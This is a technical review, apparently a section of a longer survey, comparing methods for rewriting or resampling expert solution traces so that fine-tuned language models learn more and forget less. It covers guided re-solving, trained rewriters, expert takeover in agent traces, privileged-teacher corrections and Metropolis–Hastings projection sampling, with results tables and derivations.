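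Rewriting can also make the reasoning or the answer wrong. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a program to check the final answers of rewritten mathematics solutions, and a language model to check the reasoning of those that passed. Only 53% of one-pass rewrites by Llama 3.2 1B and 66% of those by the 3B version passed both checks. The expert's text replaced the rest. Rewriting can also reduce variety, because a fixed template tends to produce answers in the same format. This matters because Hou and colleagues found that rarer solution methods help a model generalise.

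### Re-solving only the failures

If the model can already solve a problem, it does not need to see the expert's solution. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, therefore sampled ten answers to each problem from the model and kept a random correct one. If all ten were wrong, they showed the model the expert's solution, asked it to learn from the solution and solve the problem in its own way, and sampled ten more answers. They again kept a random correct answer if there was one, and otherwise used the expert's solution unchanged.

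They applied this to about 48,000 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 60% of them unaided and another 24% when shown the solution. The remaining 16% kept the expert trace. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the shares were 56%, 34% and 10%.

Seeing the solution helped the models reach correct answers, but their text for these harder problems remained improbable. On the problems that Qwen solved unaided, its own answers had an average log probability of −83, compared with −184 for the expert's. On the problems it solved only with help, its own answers averaged −259 and the expert's −281. These appear to be totals for whole answers, so length affects them, but the difference between the two sets of problems is large. The model wrote the guided answers with a solution to consult, and they can be far from what it would write without one. Choosing the most probable correct attempt, instead of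 a random one, might have narrowed the gap.

Zhao and colleagues also changed the loss in some runs, using Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), an existing method that multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token, treated as a constant. A token with probability 0.5 has half its usual influence, and one with probability 0.001 has a thousandth. They describe this as importance weighting, but they set the weight's denominator, the probability under the source of the text, to 1. The following table separates the effects of the two changes on average accuracy, in per cent, across five mathematics benchmarks.

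| Model | Before training | SFT | SFT, rewritten data | DFT | DFT, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.7 | 23.2 | 30.3 | 36.6 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.4 | 11.4 | 19.1 | 22.5 | 24.1 |

Rewriting alone added 7.1 points for Qwen and 7.8 for Llama over ordinary SFT, while the weighting alone added 13.4 for Qwen and 11.2 for Llama. Rewriting added less when combined with the weighting, 5.4 points for Qwen and 1.5 for Llama, probably because both changes reduce the influence of tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

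With DFT on Qwen, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 38.8% using only the unaided answers, to 38.4% using only the guided ones, and to 42.0% using both. The guided answers therefore add to the gain from the unaided ones, even though they stay far from the model's usual text. Zhao and colleagues did not repeat this breakdown with ordinary SFT. They tested only mathematics, so their results do not show whether the method reduces forgetting. They also used one learning rate per model, so better-tuned SFT might have scored higher than the table shows.

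### Training a model to rewrite

Wang and colleagues identify a mismatch in both methods. The model writes with an expert solution and a rewriting instruction in its context, but SFT trains it to produce the same text from the question alone. Traces of the instruction can remain in the text. For instance, one of the arithmetic rewrites published by Yang and colleagues begins with "Here is the response:", which makes sense as a reply to the rewriting request but adds nothing to the solution.

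Their alternative is to train the rewriter itself with GRPO. They freeze the base model and train a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter, that turn it into a rewriter. For each question the rewriter samples ten versions of the expert's solution, and each version earns the reward

$$r = r_{\text{task}}\left(1 + \lambda_{\text{dist}}\, r_{\text{dist}} + \lambda_{\text{div}}\, r_{\text{div}}\right).$$

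The first factor, $r_{\text{task}}$, is 1 if the version passes the checks on its answer and reasoning, and 0 otherwise, so an incorrect rewrite earns nothing however natural it sounds. The closeness reward $r_{\text{dist}}$ comes from the average loss per token under the frozen base model, given only the question:

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{|\tilde{x}|}\sum_t \log p_0(\tilde{x}_t \mid q, \tilde{x}_{<t}).$$

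A correct rewrite with a lower loss than the other correct ones in its group receives a higher reward. The diversity reward $r_{\text{div}}$ measures how much a rewrite adds to the average difference in meaning among the correct rewrites. Once trained, the rewriter produces one rewrite per question for SFT, and the expert trace again replaces any that fail the checks.

In one published example, the problem is to find the largest three-digit number in base 8 that is divisible by 7. The average loss per token is 0.74 for the expert's solution, 0.63 for a one-pass rewrite and 0.44 for the trained rewriter's version, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.48, 0.53 and 0.64. All three reach the right answer, $777_8$. The trained rewriter's version is also the most padded, with six labelled steps, the first of which restates the question. Predictable filler lowers the average,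 so a low loss per token does not mean that the difficult steps have become easier for the model to produce.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on mathematics and on general benchmarks with the mathematics questions removed. Each cell gives the average scores for mathematics and then general benchmarks, in per cent. The table shows the re-solving method without DFT's weighting.

| Training | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
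|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 / 27.3 | 18.9 / 45.2 | 10.6 / 40.5 |
| SFT on expert traces | 15.4 / 22.6 | 21.8 / 37.3 | 15.4 / 32.8 |
| SFT, one-pass rewriting | 13.8 / 23.8 | 19.8 / 40.3 | 13.8 / 35.4 |
| SFT, guided re-solving | 12.9 / 24.4 | 20.3 / 40.4 | 14.6 / 34.4 |
| SFT, trained rewriter | 15.1 / 25.9 | 21.1 / 43.2 | 16.5 / 37.6 |
| GRPO | 12.9 / 25.9 | 19.8 / 43.2 | 13.6 / 36.3 |

The two prompted methods reduced forgetting but lost part of the mathematics gain. The trained rewriter kept most or all of the gain, with about as little forgetting as GRPO. The comparison with GRPO is not quite even, because GRPO trained only an adapter while SFT changed every parameter. All the SFT runs for a given model also shared one learning rate, so a lower rate might have preserved the general scores without any rewriting.

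The closeness reward accounts for much of the benefit. Without it, the 3B model's general score fell from 43.2% to 39.4%, while its mathematics score barely changed. Without the diversity reward, the general score fell to 40.9% and the mathematics score fell from 21.1% to 20.2%. A rewriter trained only for correctness passed the checks more often than the full version (78% against 75%), but the model trained on its text had a general score of 39.2%, so more correct rewrites alone did not reduce forgetting.

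Training the 3B rewriter took 38 GPU-hours, compared with about 6 for the SFT that followed, but the rewriter may not need retraining for every subject. Wang and colleagues used the rewriter trained on mathematics to restate answers to medical exam questions. The model fine-tuned on these answers scored 63.9% on medicine and 43.2% on the general benchmarks, compared with 64.8% and 35.6% for ordinary SFT. The rewriter had apparently learned something about how its base model writes, beyond how to present mathematics.

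### Letting the expert take over partway

Rewriting changes the text that a model learns to produce. An agent's errors can also compound, a problem that Ross and colleagues addressed with DAgger. A programming agent might take 80 turns to fix a bug. If it opens the wrong file on turn 5, traces in which the expert went straight to the right file offer little guidance on how to recover.

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to language models. The student, the model being trained, starts a task, and at a random turn between 0 and 30 a stronger model, the expert, takes over and works until the end. The expert isn't told that another model took the earlier turns. In one trace, the student spends 29 turns failing to locate a bug before the expert finds it, fixes it and tests the fix. The researchers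 keep only traces whose final code passes all the tests, and SFT applies the loss only to the expert's turns. The student's turns remain in the context, so the student learns what an expert would do after a start like its own.

Takeover produces a complete program, so tests can filter out failed attempts, which is not possible with DAgger's single-step corrections. However, takeover loses DAgger's theoretical guarantee because the student does not reach all of the situations by itself.

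The larger of their two students was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on 2,000 traces from the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

| Further training of the 32B student | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert traces | 36.0% |
| 961 takeover and 961 full expert traces | 39.0% |
| 961 takeover and 2,000 full expert traces | 40.0% |
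| The same, with the loss on the student's turns too | 31.8% |
| The same takeover mix, without removing repetitive traces | 36.4% |

Takeover traces therefore helped more than additional full expert traces, though a mixture of the two worked better than either alone. Later takeovers helped slightly more. In a comparison of equal-sized sets, traces that switched within the first seven turns led to 31.0% of issues resolved, and traces that switched after turn 15 led to 32.6%, a difference of eight issues.

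Training on traces written entirely by the student brought the 7-billion-parameter student little or no improvement and made the 32-billion-parameter one much worse, even though every trace had passed the tests. Including the student's turns in the loss also erased nearly all the benefit of training on the expert's turns. A passing test shows that the final code works, but the trace may still contain many bad decisions. Some problems were easy enough for the student to solve even after it had become stuck in a loop, rereading the same files. Such loops appeared in only 3.6% of the larger student's traces and 8.5% of the smaller one's, yet removing them raised the scores by 3.6 and 6 points.

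Lauffer and colleagues collected the student's traces before fine-tuning began, so their result is not good evidence against on-policy training. Chen and colleagues also saw harm from fixed samples of this kind. The result from Lauffer and colleagues does show that text can be probable under the model and still not be worth imitating. In the takeover method, the student learns to imitate the expert's actions in situations that the student itself reached.

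*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) compares a similar scheme with one in which the student and teacher alternate at random and the teacher acts less often as training proceeds. In both, the teacher also records what it would have done on the student's turns, and the student trains on those actions too. The paper uses Qwen3 students with 4 and 8 billion parameters and a 30-billion-parameter teacher, and tests on 466 of the SWE-bench Verified issues.

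| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT on full teacher traces | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student acts alone, teacher scores its tokens | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Teacher takes over partway | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher alternate | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Takeover again beat SFT on full traces, by 1.6 and 3.9 points, but alternating beat both. The low GRPO scores are not a fair measure of reinforcement learning, because that run used only 293 tasks while the other methods had 2,338. Li and colleagues also found that a student acting alone learned slowly at first, because its early attempts rarely reached a point where the teacher's comments were useful. Neither they nor Lauffer and colleagues tested whether the agents lost unrelated abilities.

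### Corrections from an expert with privileged information

The expert in these experiments is a stronger model, but a model of ordinary ability can also give good corrections if it knows something the student does not. *Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2025) introduces LEAP, a method based on this idea. The student first trains on demonstrations and then attempts new tasks. When it fails, a teacher reads the attempt along with privileged information, such as where the objects in a text game are hidden, and rewrites the student's reasoning and action at the steps that need it. The student trains on the corrections with SFT, and the cycle repeats.

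In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, a Llama 3 8B student initially succeeded on 65.7% of unfamiliar tasks. GPT-4o, which supplied the corrections, had the same success rate when it played without privileged information. The student's success rate rose to 91.0% after one round of corrections, fell to 83.6% after the second, and reached 91.8% after the third. In an online shopping task, the student's score rose from 29.4 to 61.8, slightly above GPT-4o's 58.4.

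But the teacher must not use its privileged information too freely. Suppose the task is to put two kettles in a cabinet, and the teacher has been given the location of one, stove burner 4. A fully informed teacher tells the student to go to that burner because the kettle is there. The action is right, but the student has no access to the reason, and in another house the kettle will be somewhere else. A teacher with no privileged information suggests cabinets or countertops, which is reasonable advice the student could follow, but it leads to the wrong place. The most useful correction sends the student to the burner and gives the reason that kettles are often on stoves or countertops.

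Choudhury and Sodhi tested five teachers whose prompts allowed increasing use of the privileged information. The students initially succeeded in 65.7% of tasks. After one round of training, they succeeded in 73.1% with the most restricted teacher, 91.0% with the middle one, and 5.2% with the least restricted.

They express the trade-off as a lower bound on the performance of the best student $\pi$ after $N$ rounds with teacher $\pi^E$:

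$$\frac{J(\pi)}{T} \geq \frac{J(\pi^E)}{T} - H(\pi^E)\left[\epsilon(\pi^E, T) + \gamma(N)\right].$$

Here $J$ is the total reward over $T$ steps. The realizability gap $\epsilon$ measures how far the teacher's actions differ from those of the best policy that sees only what the student sees. The factor $H$ reflects how hard it is to recover from a mistake, and $\gamma$ is the average regret of the training updates. More privileged information raises the teacher's performance, the first term on the right, but can widen the gap $\epsilon$. The bound does not predict the best balance, which in practice depended on the wording of the teacher's prompt.

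With that balance, the teacher need not be a stronger model. When Llama 3 8B corrected its own attempts using the privileged information, its success rate in ALFWorld rose from 65.7% to 82.1% after one round and 91.8% after two, matching the best result with GPT-4o as teacher. Self-correction also helped in the shopping task, but the student did not reach GPT-4o's level. Choudhury and Sodhi suggest that some tasks need a stronger teacher to work out what the privileged information implies.

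## How does projection sampling turn an expert's trace into one the model could have written?

The rewriting methods described so far rely on a prompt or a hand-weighted reward to specify a good rewrite. Karan and colleagues instead define the target as the policy closest to the base model among all policies that write only traces equivalent to the expert's. They sample from it using a procedure they call *projection sampling*. Given the expert's trace, the base model writes its own version, then repeatedly regenerates the end of it. The sampler keeps the changes that make the text more natural for the model. Ordinary SFT on the finished traces follows.

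### The nearest correct distribution

For a fixed question, let $p$ be the base model's distribution over traces, and let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of traces equivalent to the expert's. In mathematics and chemistry, a trace is equivalent if it uses the information in the expert's trace and reaches the right final answer. For open-ended medical questions, a trace is equivalent if a grading model, GPT-5-mini, judges that it has the same factual content as the expert's.

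Now consider every policy $\pi$ that writes only traces in $\mathcal{C}$. An expert who always gives the same correct solution is one such policy. To find the policy with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$, add up the base model's probability on $\mathcal{C}$ and rescale it:

$$Z = \sum_{x \in \mathcal{C}} p(x), \qquad p_{\mathcal{C}}(x) = \begin{cases} p(x)/Z & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{C}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

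Since $\pi$ gives no probability to traces outside $\mathcal{C}$, and $p(x) = Z\,p_{\mathcal{C}}(x)$ inside it,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \sum_{x \in \mathcal{C}} \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{Z\,p_{\mathcal{C}}(x)} = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_{\mathcal{C}}) - \log Z.$$

The term $-\log Z$ is the same for every $\pi$, and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_{\mathcal{C}})$ is zero only when $\pi = p_{\mathcal{C}}$, so the nearest policy is the base model with all other traces removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. This is the information projection that Shenfeld and colleagues used to choose labels for their digit network, applied here to whole traces.

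Suppose the base model answers a question wrongly 90% of the time and can write only three correct traces, and the expert's trace is the least probable of the three.

| Trace | Base model | Expert | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, in the model's usual style | 0.08 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Correct, in a less usual style | 0.015 | 0 | 0.15 |
| The expert's own trace | 0.005 | 1 | 0.05 |
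| KL divergence from the base model | 0 | 5.30 | 2.30 |

The divergence in nats (the unit for natural logarithms) is $-\ln 0.005 = 5.30$ for the expert and $-\ln Z = -\ln 0.10 = 2.30$ for the projection. The projection keeps all three correct traces, including the expert's, in their original proportions. A policy that always wrote the most probable correct trace would have a divergence of $-\ln 0.08 = 2.53$, so it is not the nearest policy to the model.

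The formula also limits what any rewriting can achieve, because no policy that stays within $\mathcal{C}$ can have a divergence below $-\ln Z$. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a trace in $\mathcal{C}$, this minimum is 13.8 nats, however well the text imitates the model's style. On hard problems, projected traces can be much closer than the expert's to what the model usually writes, but still far from it.

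### Why the training signal survives on hard problems

Suppose for the moment that samples from the projection are available. Let $p_\theta$ be the model with parameters $\theta$, and $Z(\theta)$ its probability of writing a trace in $\mathcal{C}$. If $\mathcal{C}$ contains every correct trace, $Z(\theta)$ is the success rate. Because $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$,

$$\nabla \log Z(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{C}} \nabla p_\theta(x) = \sum_{x \in \mathcal{C}} \frac{p_\theta(x)}{Z(\theta)}\, \nabla \log p_\theta(x).$$

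At the start of fine-tuning, $p_\theta$ is the base model and the weights $p_\theta(x)/Z(\theta)$ are the projection's probabilities, so the right-hand side is the average of $\nabla \log p_\theta(x)$ over projected samples. SFT on those samples moves the parameters in this direction. The first SFT step therefore raises the log of the success probability as fast as a small step of that size can.

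Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for traces in $\mathcal{C}$ and 0 for the rest maximises $Z(\theta)$ itself, and

$$\nabla Z(\theta) = Z(\theta)\, \nabla \log Z(\theta).$$

For a single problem, the two methods push the model in the same direction, as Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, but the policy gradient is only $Z$ times as large as the SFT gradient, where $Z$ is the success rate. GRPO partly compensates because it divides its advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is $\sqrt{Z(1-Z)}$. The table below gives the expected size of each gradient relative to the SFT gradient, assuming a very large group for GRPO.

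| Success rate | Plain policy gradient | GRPO | SFT on projected samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1 |

These factors determine how much each problem counts when a batch mixes easy and hard problems. But at a success rate of one in a million, a group of eight rollouts almost never contains a success, and without one GRPO has no gradient to scale. Projected samples, by contrast, are all successes by definition.

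*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same identity to modify reinforcement learning. Its method, MaxRL, averages $\nabla \log p_\theta$ over the successful rollouts only, dividing by the number of successes instead of the number of rollouts. This gives hard problems more weight. However, the rollouts still come from the model without help, so a problem with no successes contributes nothing. With $N$ rollouts, the basic form of the method follows the gradient

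$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla\, \text{pass@}k,$$

which approaches $\nabla \log Z$ only as $N$ grows.

The identity holds exactly only at the first step. Once the parameters change, the gradient of $\log Z(\theta)$ requires samples from the projection of the *current* model, but the training set still comes from the base model. With unlimited samples this would do little harm, because SFT would converge to $p_{\mathcal{C}}$, a model that keeps the base model's way of answering but is never wrong. But Karan and colleagues produce only one trace per question, so long training carries the same risk as the fixed samples that Chen and colleagues tested.

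### Moving from one correct trace to another

Sampling from the projection is easy when the base model often succeeds, because we can generate traces and discard the wrong ones. This takes $1/Z$ attempts on average, which is ten in the toy case and a million on the hardest problems. We can instead start from an expert trace, which is already in $\mathcal{C}$, but we then have to move from it to other members of $\mathcal{C}$ in the right proportions.

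The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm does this. It dates from a 1953 physics paper by Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues, which W. K. Hastings generalised in 1970. The algorithm keeps a current trace $x$ and draws a candidate $x'$ from a *proposal distribution* $\kappa(x' \mid x)$. It replaces $x$ with $x'$ with probability

$$A(x \to x') = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{p_{\mathcal{C}}(x')\,\kappa(x \mid x')}{p_{\mathcal{C}}(x)\,\kappa(x' \mid x)}\right\},$$

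and otherwise keeps $x$ for another step. A candidate outside $\mathcal{C}$ has $p_{\mathcal{C}}(x') = 0$, so the algorithm always rejects it. For a candidate inside $\mathcal{C}$, the unknown constant $Z$ cancels and the ratio $p_{\mathcal{C}}(x')/p_{\mathcal{C}}(x)$ becomes $p(x')/p(x)$, which the base model can compute. The two $\kappa$ terms correct for the fact that some traces come up as candidates more often than others.

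In the toy case, suppose each step proposes one of the other two correct traces at random. The algorithm always accepts a move from the expert's trace to the trace with probability 0.08, because that trace is 16 times as probable. It accepts the reverse move one time in 16. In the long run, it visits the more probable trace 16 times as often as the expert's, which matches their probabilities of 0.80 and 0.05 under the projection.

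The same balance holds for any pair of traces. If the current trace already follows $p_{\mathcal{C}}$, the probability of moving from $x$ to a different trace $x'$ in one step is

$$p_{\mathcal{C}}(x)\,\kappa(x' \mid x)\,A(x \to x') = \min\{\,p_{\mathcal{C}}(x)\,\kappa(x' \mid x),\; p_{\mathcal{C}}(x')\,\kappa(x \mid x')\,\}.$$

The right-hand side is symmetric in $x$ and $x'$, so equal probability flows in both directions and $p_{\mathcal{C}}$ stays the same. Standard results then guarantee convergence to $p_{\mathcal{C}}$ from any starting trace if the proposals can eventually reach every trace in $\mathcal{C}$ and do not cycle through them at fixed intervals.

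Convergence is a promise about infinitely many steps. Karan and colleagues also prove something about each single step. Let $\pi_k$ be the distribution of the current trace after $k$ steps, with $\pi_0$ the expert's own distribution, and let $\Psi$ be the operation of taking one step. By the *data processing inequality*, passing two distributions through the same random operation cannot increase the KL divergence between them. Since a step leaves the projection unchanged,

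$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1} \,\|\, p_{\mathcal{C}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\Psi(\pi_k) \,\|\, \Psi(p_{\mathcal{C}})) \leq \mathrm{KL}(\pi_k \,\|\, p_{\mathcal{C}}).$$

For policies within $\mathcal{C}$, the divergence from the base model is the divergence from the projection plus the constant $-\log Z$, so it follows that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1} \,\|\, p) \leq \mathrm{KL}(\pi_k \,\|\, p).$$

Stopping early therefore never leaves the data further from the base model than they were at the start. The result applies to the distribution, so an individual trace can still become less probable in a given step. It also doesn't rule out steps that make no progress.

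*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) introduced TRICE, an earlier method that trains language models on samples from a Metropolis–Hastings chain. TRICE stores one rationale per question, starting with rationales that the model wrote with the correct answer in view, as in STaR. During training, the current model writes new rationales from the question alone. The proposal and base terms in the ratio then cancel, so TRICE replaces the stored rationale whenever the new one is correct. Unlike projection sampling, TRICE keeps its samples up to date as the model changes. But a replacement again takes $1/Z$ attempts on average, so on hard problems the stored rationale hardly ever changes. Projection sampling shows the model the expert's trace so that its candidates are correct much more often than the unaided model's.

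### Regenerating the end of a trace

The sampler comes from *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025), which used it to get better answers from a base model at inference time, without training or an expert. Karan and Du sampled from the *power distribution*, proportional to $p(x)^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 4$, a trace that was 16 times as probable as another becomes 65,536 times as probable. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after GRPO. Projection sampling uses the same sampler but sets $\alpha = 1$ and restricts the traces to $\mathcal{C}$.

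To make a candidate, the sampler picks a position $m$ in the current trace uniformly at random, keeps the text before it, and has the model write a new ending. The base model's probability of the shared opening cancels in the acceptance ratio. With $\tau$ for the expert's trace and $x_{\geq m}$ for the tokens from position $m$ onwards, the rule for a given cut becomes

$$A = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(x'_{\geq m} \mid x_{<m})}{p(x_{\geq m} \mid x_{<m})} \cdot \frac{\kappa(x_{\geq m} \mid x_{<m}, \tau)}{\kappa(x'_{\geq m} \mid x_{<m}, \tau)}\right\}.$$

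The base model supplies both $p$ and $\kappa$. For $p$, its context is the question and the draft so far, and for $\kappa$, the context also includes the expert's trace and an instruction. The rule compares $p/\kappa$ for the new ending with $p/\kappa$ for the old one. This ratio is low for an ending that the model is likely to write with the expert's trace in its context but unlikely to write without it.

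For example, suppose the old ending has probability $10^{-20}$ without the expert's trace in the prompt and $10^{-15}$ with it, while the new ending has $10^{-18}$ and $10^{-10}$. Given only the question, the new ending is 100 times as probable as the old one. But with the expert's trace in the prompt, it is 100,000 times as likely to be proposed, so the rule accepts it only once in a thousand tries. Without this correction, the finished traces would contain too much of whatever the prompt encourages.

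The proposal prompt contains the question, the expert's solution and the partial response. It instructs the model to continue "in your own words", stay logically consistent with the solution and finish with a complete and correct answer. The chemistry version also requires the final answer to match the expert's exactly. Qu and colleagues use similar templates to guide rollouts in reinforcement learning.

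Starting with a full-length trace would be slow, because almost every change near the beginning means regenerating hundreds of tokens and hoping that all of them turn out well. Karan and Du therefore build the trace in blocks, and projection sampling does the same:

1. The model reads the prompt and writes the first block.
2. The sampler cuts the draft at a random position, the model writes a new ending up to the end of the block, and the acceptance rule decides which version to keep. This happens ten times.
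3. The model extends the surviving draft by another block, and the sampler again makes ten attempts to improve it, with cuts anywhere from the first token to the last.
4. The process continues until the trace is complete.

The chain in the proof starts from the expert's trace, whereas the algorithm starts from text that the model wrote after reading that trace. With no improvement steps, the method is a one-pass rewrite. While the draft is incomplete, it has no final answer to compare with the expert's, so membership of $\mathcal{C}$ has no clear meaning. Each new block also changes the target distribution. The guarantee that the divergence cannot increase therefore applies to repeated steps at a fixed length, not to the whole construction from the first block to the last.

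### Cost

At stage $k$, the draft is $kB$ tokens long for a block size of $B$, and a random cut removes half of it on average. For a trace of $T$ tokens and $N$ attempts per stage, the expected number of generated tokens is

$$N \sum_{k=1}^{T/B} \frac{kB}{2} \approx \frac{N T^2}{4B}.$$

Karan and colleagues use ten attempts per block and a maximum of 1,856 tokens split into 32 blocks of 58 tokens each. A full-length trace takes 320 attempts and about 148,000 generated tokens, 80 times the length of the trace. (The paper gives 32 as the "block number" but uses the same letter for the block size. If each block is 32 tokens long, the total is about 269,000.) Eight GRPO rollouts of the same length take about 15,000 tokens, so preparing the trace takes about as much generation as ten passes of GRPO over the problem.

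Most solutions are shorter than the maximum, and the number of tokens needed falls with the square of the length. A trace that ends after 464 tokens, a quarter of the maximum, needs about 9,300 tokens, the equivalent of two and a half GRPO passes. Projection sampling also does this work only once, before fine-tuning, while power sampling has to repeat its search for every question a user asks. In Karan and Du's mathematics experiments, power sampling used about nine times the usual number of tokens.

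Larger blocks would save tokens, but each stage would then have more new text to improve in the same number of attempts.

### Whether ten attempts are enough

Power sampling also used ten attempts. Karan and Du found that accuracy rose until about ten and then levelled off, with a gain of at most three or four points between two attempts and ten. Accuracy measures the quality of the answers but doesn't show how close the samples came to the target distribution, and later work suggests that uniform cuts explore that distribution slowly.

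Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a follow-up also titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, point out that a solution usually contains a few real decisions, such as whether to use induction or contradiction, followed by long stretches that work out the consequences. If the decision comes at token 20 of a 1,856-token draft, a uniform cut reaches back that far only about 1% of the time, so nearly all the attempts rephrase details within the approach already chosen. Using a simplified model of reasoning as a branching tree, they prove that the number of steps required with uniform cuts grows at least in proportion to the length of the trace divided by the position of the first decision. In this example, that ratio is 1,856/20, or about 93.

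Building the trace in blocks helps because cuts are more likely to fall among the early tokens while the draft is short. Over all 32 stages, about 14 of the 320 cuts would fall within the first 20 tokens, three or four of them during the first stage. In that stage, however, the sampler evaluates an opening by the probability of 58 tokens, before it is clear whether the rest of the solution will read naturally.

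Zhou and colleagues instead cut where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly increases. When they regenerated 16 endings from such positions, the number of different final answers averaged 63% of the number of endings, compared with 47% for positions with the smallest increases. The new cuts raised Qwen2.5-7B's MATH500 score with power sampling from 67.4% to 71.9%. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of uniform cuts and also directs the search to uncertain positions.

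Karan and colleagues keep the uniform cuts. Slow movement between approaches may matter less here than in power sampling, because every proposal is supposed to stay consistent with the expert's solution. The sampler then mainly searches for a natural way to express that solution. If the model would be more likely to use a different correct method, the projection onto all correct traces would give that method more weight, but ten attempts under this prompt are unlikely to find it.

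### The shortcut in practice

The full acceptance rule needs the probability of the old ending under the proposal prompt. That prompt includes the partial response, so it changes with every cut, and the model has to score the old ending again each time. To avoid this extra pass, Karan and colleagues drop the $\kappa$ terms and the random decision. They accept a candidate if it is more probable than the current trace under the base model and reject it otherwise.

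This is hill-climbing, because it never moves to a less probable trace and ends at the most probable one it can find. Karan and Du described this behaviour as the limit of power sampling as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, and warned that maximising likelihood is not necessarily best for reasoning. In their experiments $\alpha = 4$ worked best, although accuracy changed little for any value above 2.

The toy case shows what happens to the guarantees. Both rules start from the expert's trace and propose one of the other two correct traces at random. The figures are KL divergences from the base model, in nats.

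| Steps | Metropolis–Hastings | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.30 | 5.30 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 2.34 | 2.38 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 2.36 |
| 4 | 2.30 | 2.40 |
| Limit | 2.30 | 2.53 |

Under the shortcut, the divergence falls quickly and then starts to rise, because the sampler loses the less probable correct traces and ends with a single answer. Hill-climbing does not leave the projection unchanged, so the convergence proof and the proof that no step can increase the divergence don't apply to it. The gradient identity doesn't apply either, so SFT on the limit would raise the probability of one correct trace instead of following the gradient of the success probability.

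How much this matters depends on how close the sampler gets to the most probable solution. In the toy case, even the worst outcome is much nearer to the base model than the expert's trace is. With real traces and ten attempts per block, the sampler probably stops well short of the most probable solution, and Karan and colleagues measured a divergence that kept falling up to ten steps. Loss of variety is a more plausible concern, since the shortcut always favors common phrasing over rare phrasing.

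A candidate may also end earlier than the trace it would replace, which complicates the comparison. If the sampler compares total probabilities, it favours short endings because fewer token probabilities below one are multiplied together. If it compares averages per token, it favours predictable padding. The full rule partly counters these preferences, because the $\kappa$ terms penalise endings that are too likely given the prompt.

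### What comes out

One of the published pairs answers a multiple-choice question about the molar weight of oxane-2,3,4,5-tetrol. The expert trace, written by GPT-5, opens with "To find the molar weight of the molecule", works out the formula C5H10O5, and adds up the contributions of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen to get 150.13 grams per mole. The version for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct keeps the chemistry and the order of the steps almost unchanged and reaches the same formula and total, but the wording and layout differ. It begins with "Starting with the IUPAC name", introduces the arithmetic with "Let's break down the calculation", and sets it out as a numbered list with the elements in bold, a format this chat model often uses.

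The resampled trace also contains an error. It calls oxane "a five-membered ring containing one oxygen atom", whereas the expert correctly describes it as a ring of six atoms. The mistake does not affect the formula or the answer, so a test of the final answer still treats the trace as equivalent to the expert's. The base model's probabilities do not prevent such errors, because a false statement can be as likely under the model as a true one.

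Some traces also lose the right answer. The algorithm as written doesn't check the answer and relies on the prompt to keep each draft within $\mathcal{C}$. After sampling, 94.3% of the chemistry traces for Qwen were still correct, as were 93.9% of those for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, 95.3% of the mathematics traces and 95.9% of the medical ones. About 100 of the 1,800 chemistry solutions for Qwen were therefore wrong, and SFT trains on them too. The final-answer check that Yang and colleagues applied to their rewrites would catch these errors for any question with a definite answer.

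## Does fine-tuning on projected traces beat plain fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-distillation?

Karan and colleagues compared SFT on projected traces with other training methods in chemistry, medicine and hard mathematics. In chemistry and medicine, models trained on projected traces did better on the new task than models trained on the original expert traces, and on average they retained more of their older skills. They outperformed self-distillation less consistently. In mathematics, they also scored higher than models trained with reinforcement learning, but those reinforcement learning scores appear to come mostly from models trained on other tasks.

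### The experiments

Karan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 1,800 chemistry questions and tested them on 600 others. The questions ask, for example, for a molecule's molar weight, the product of a reaction or a balanced equation. GPT-5 wrote the expert traces. For medicine, they trained the same Qwen model on 19,704 clinical questions with expert answers, and GPT-5-mini graded its answers to 1,000 other questions. The mathematics problems came from the three hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems with worked solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model without instruction tuning, on 8,230 of these problems and tested it on 1,024 others.

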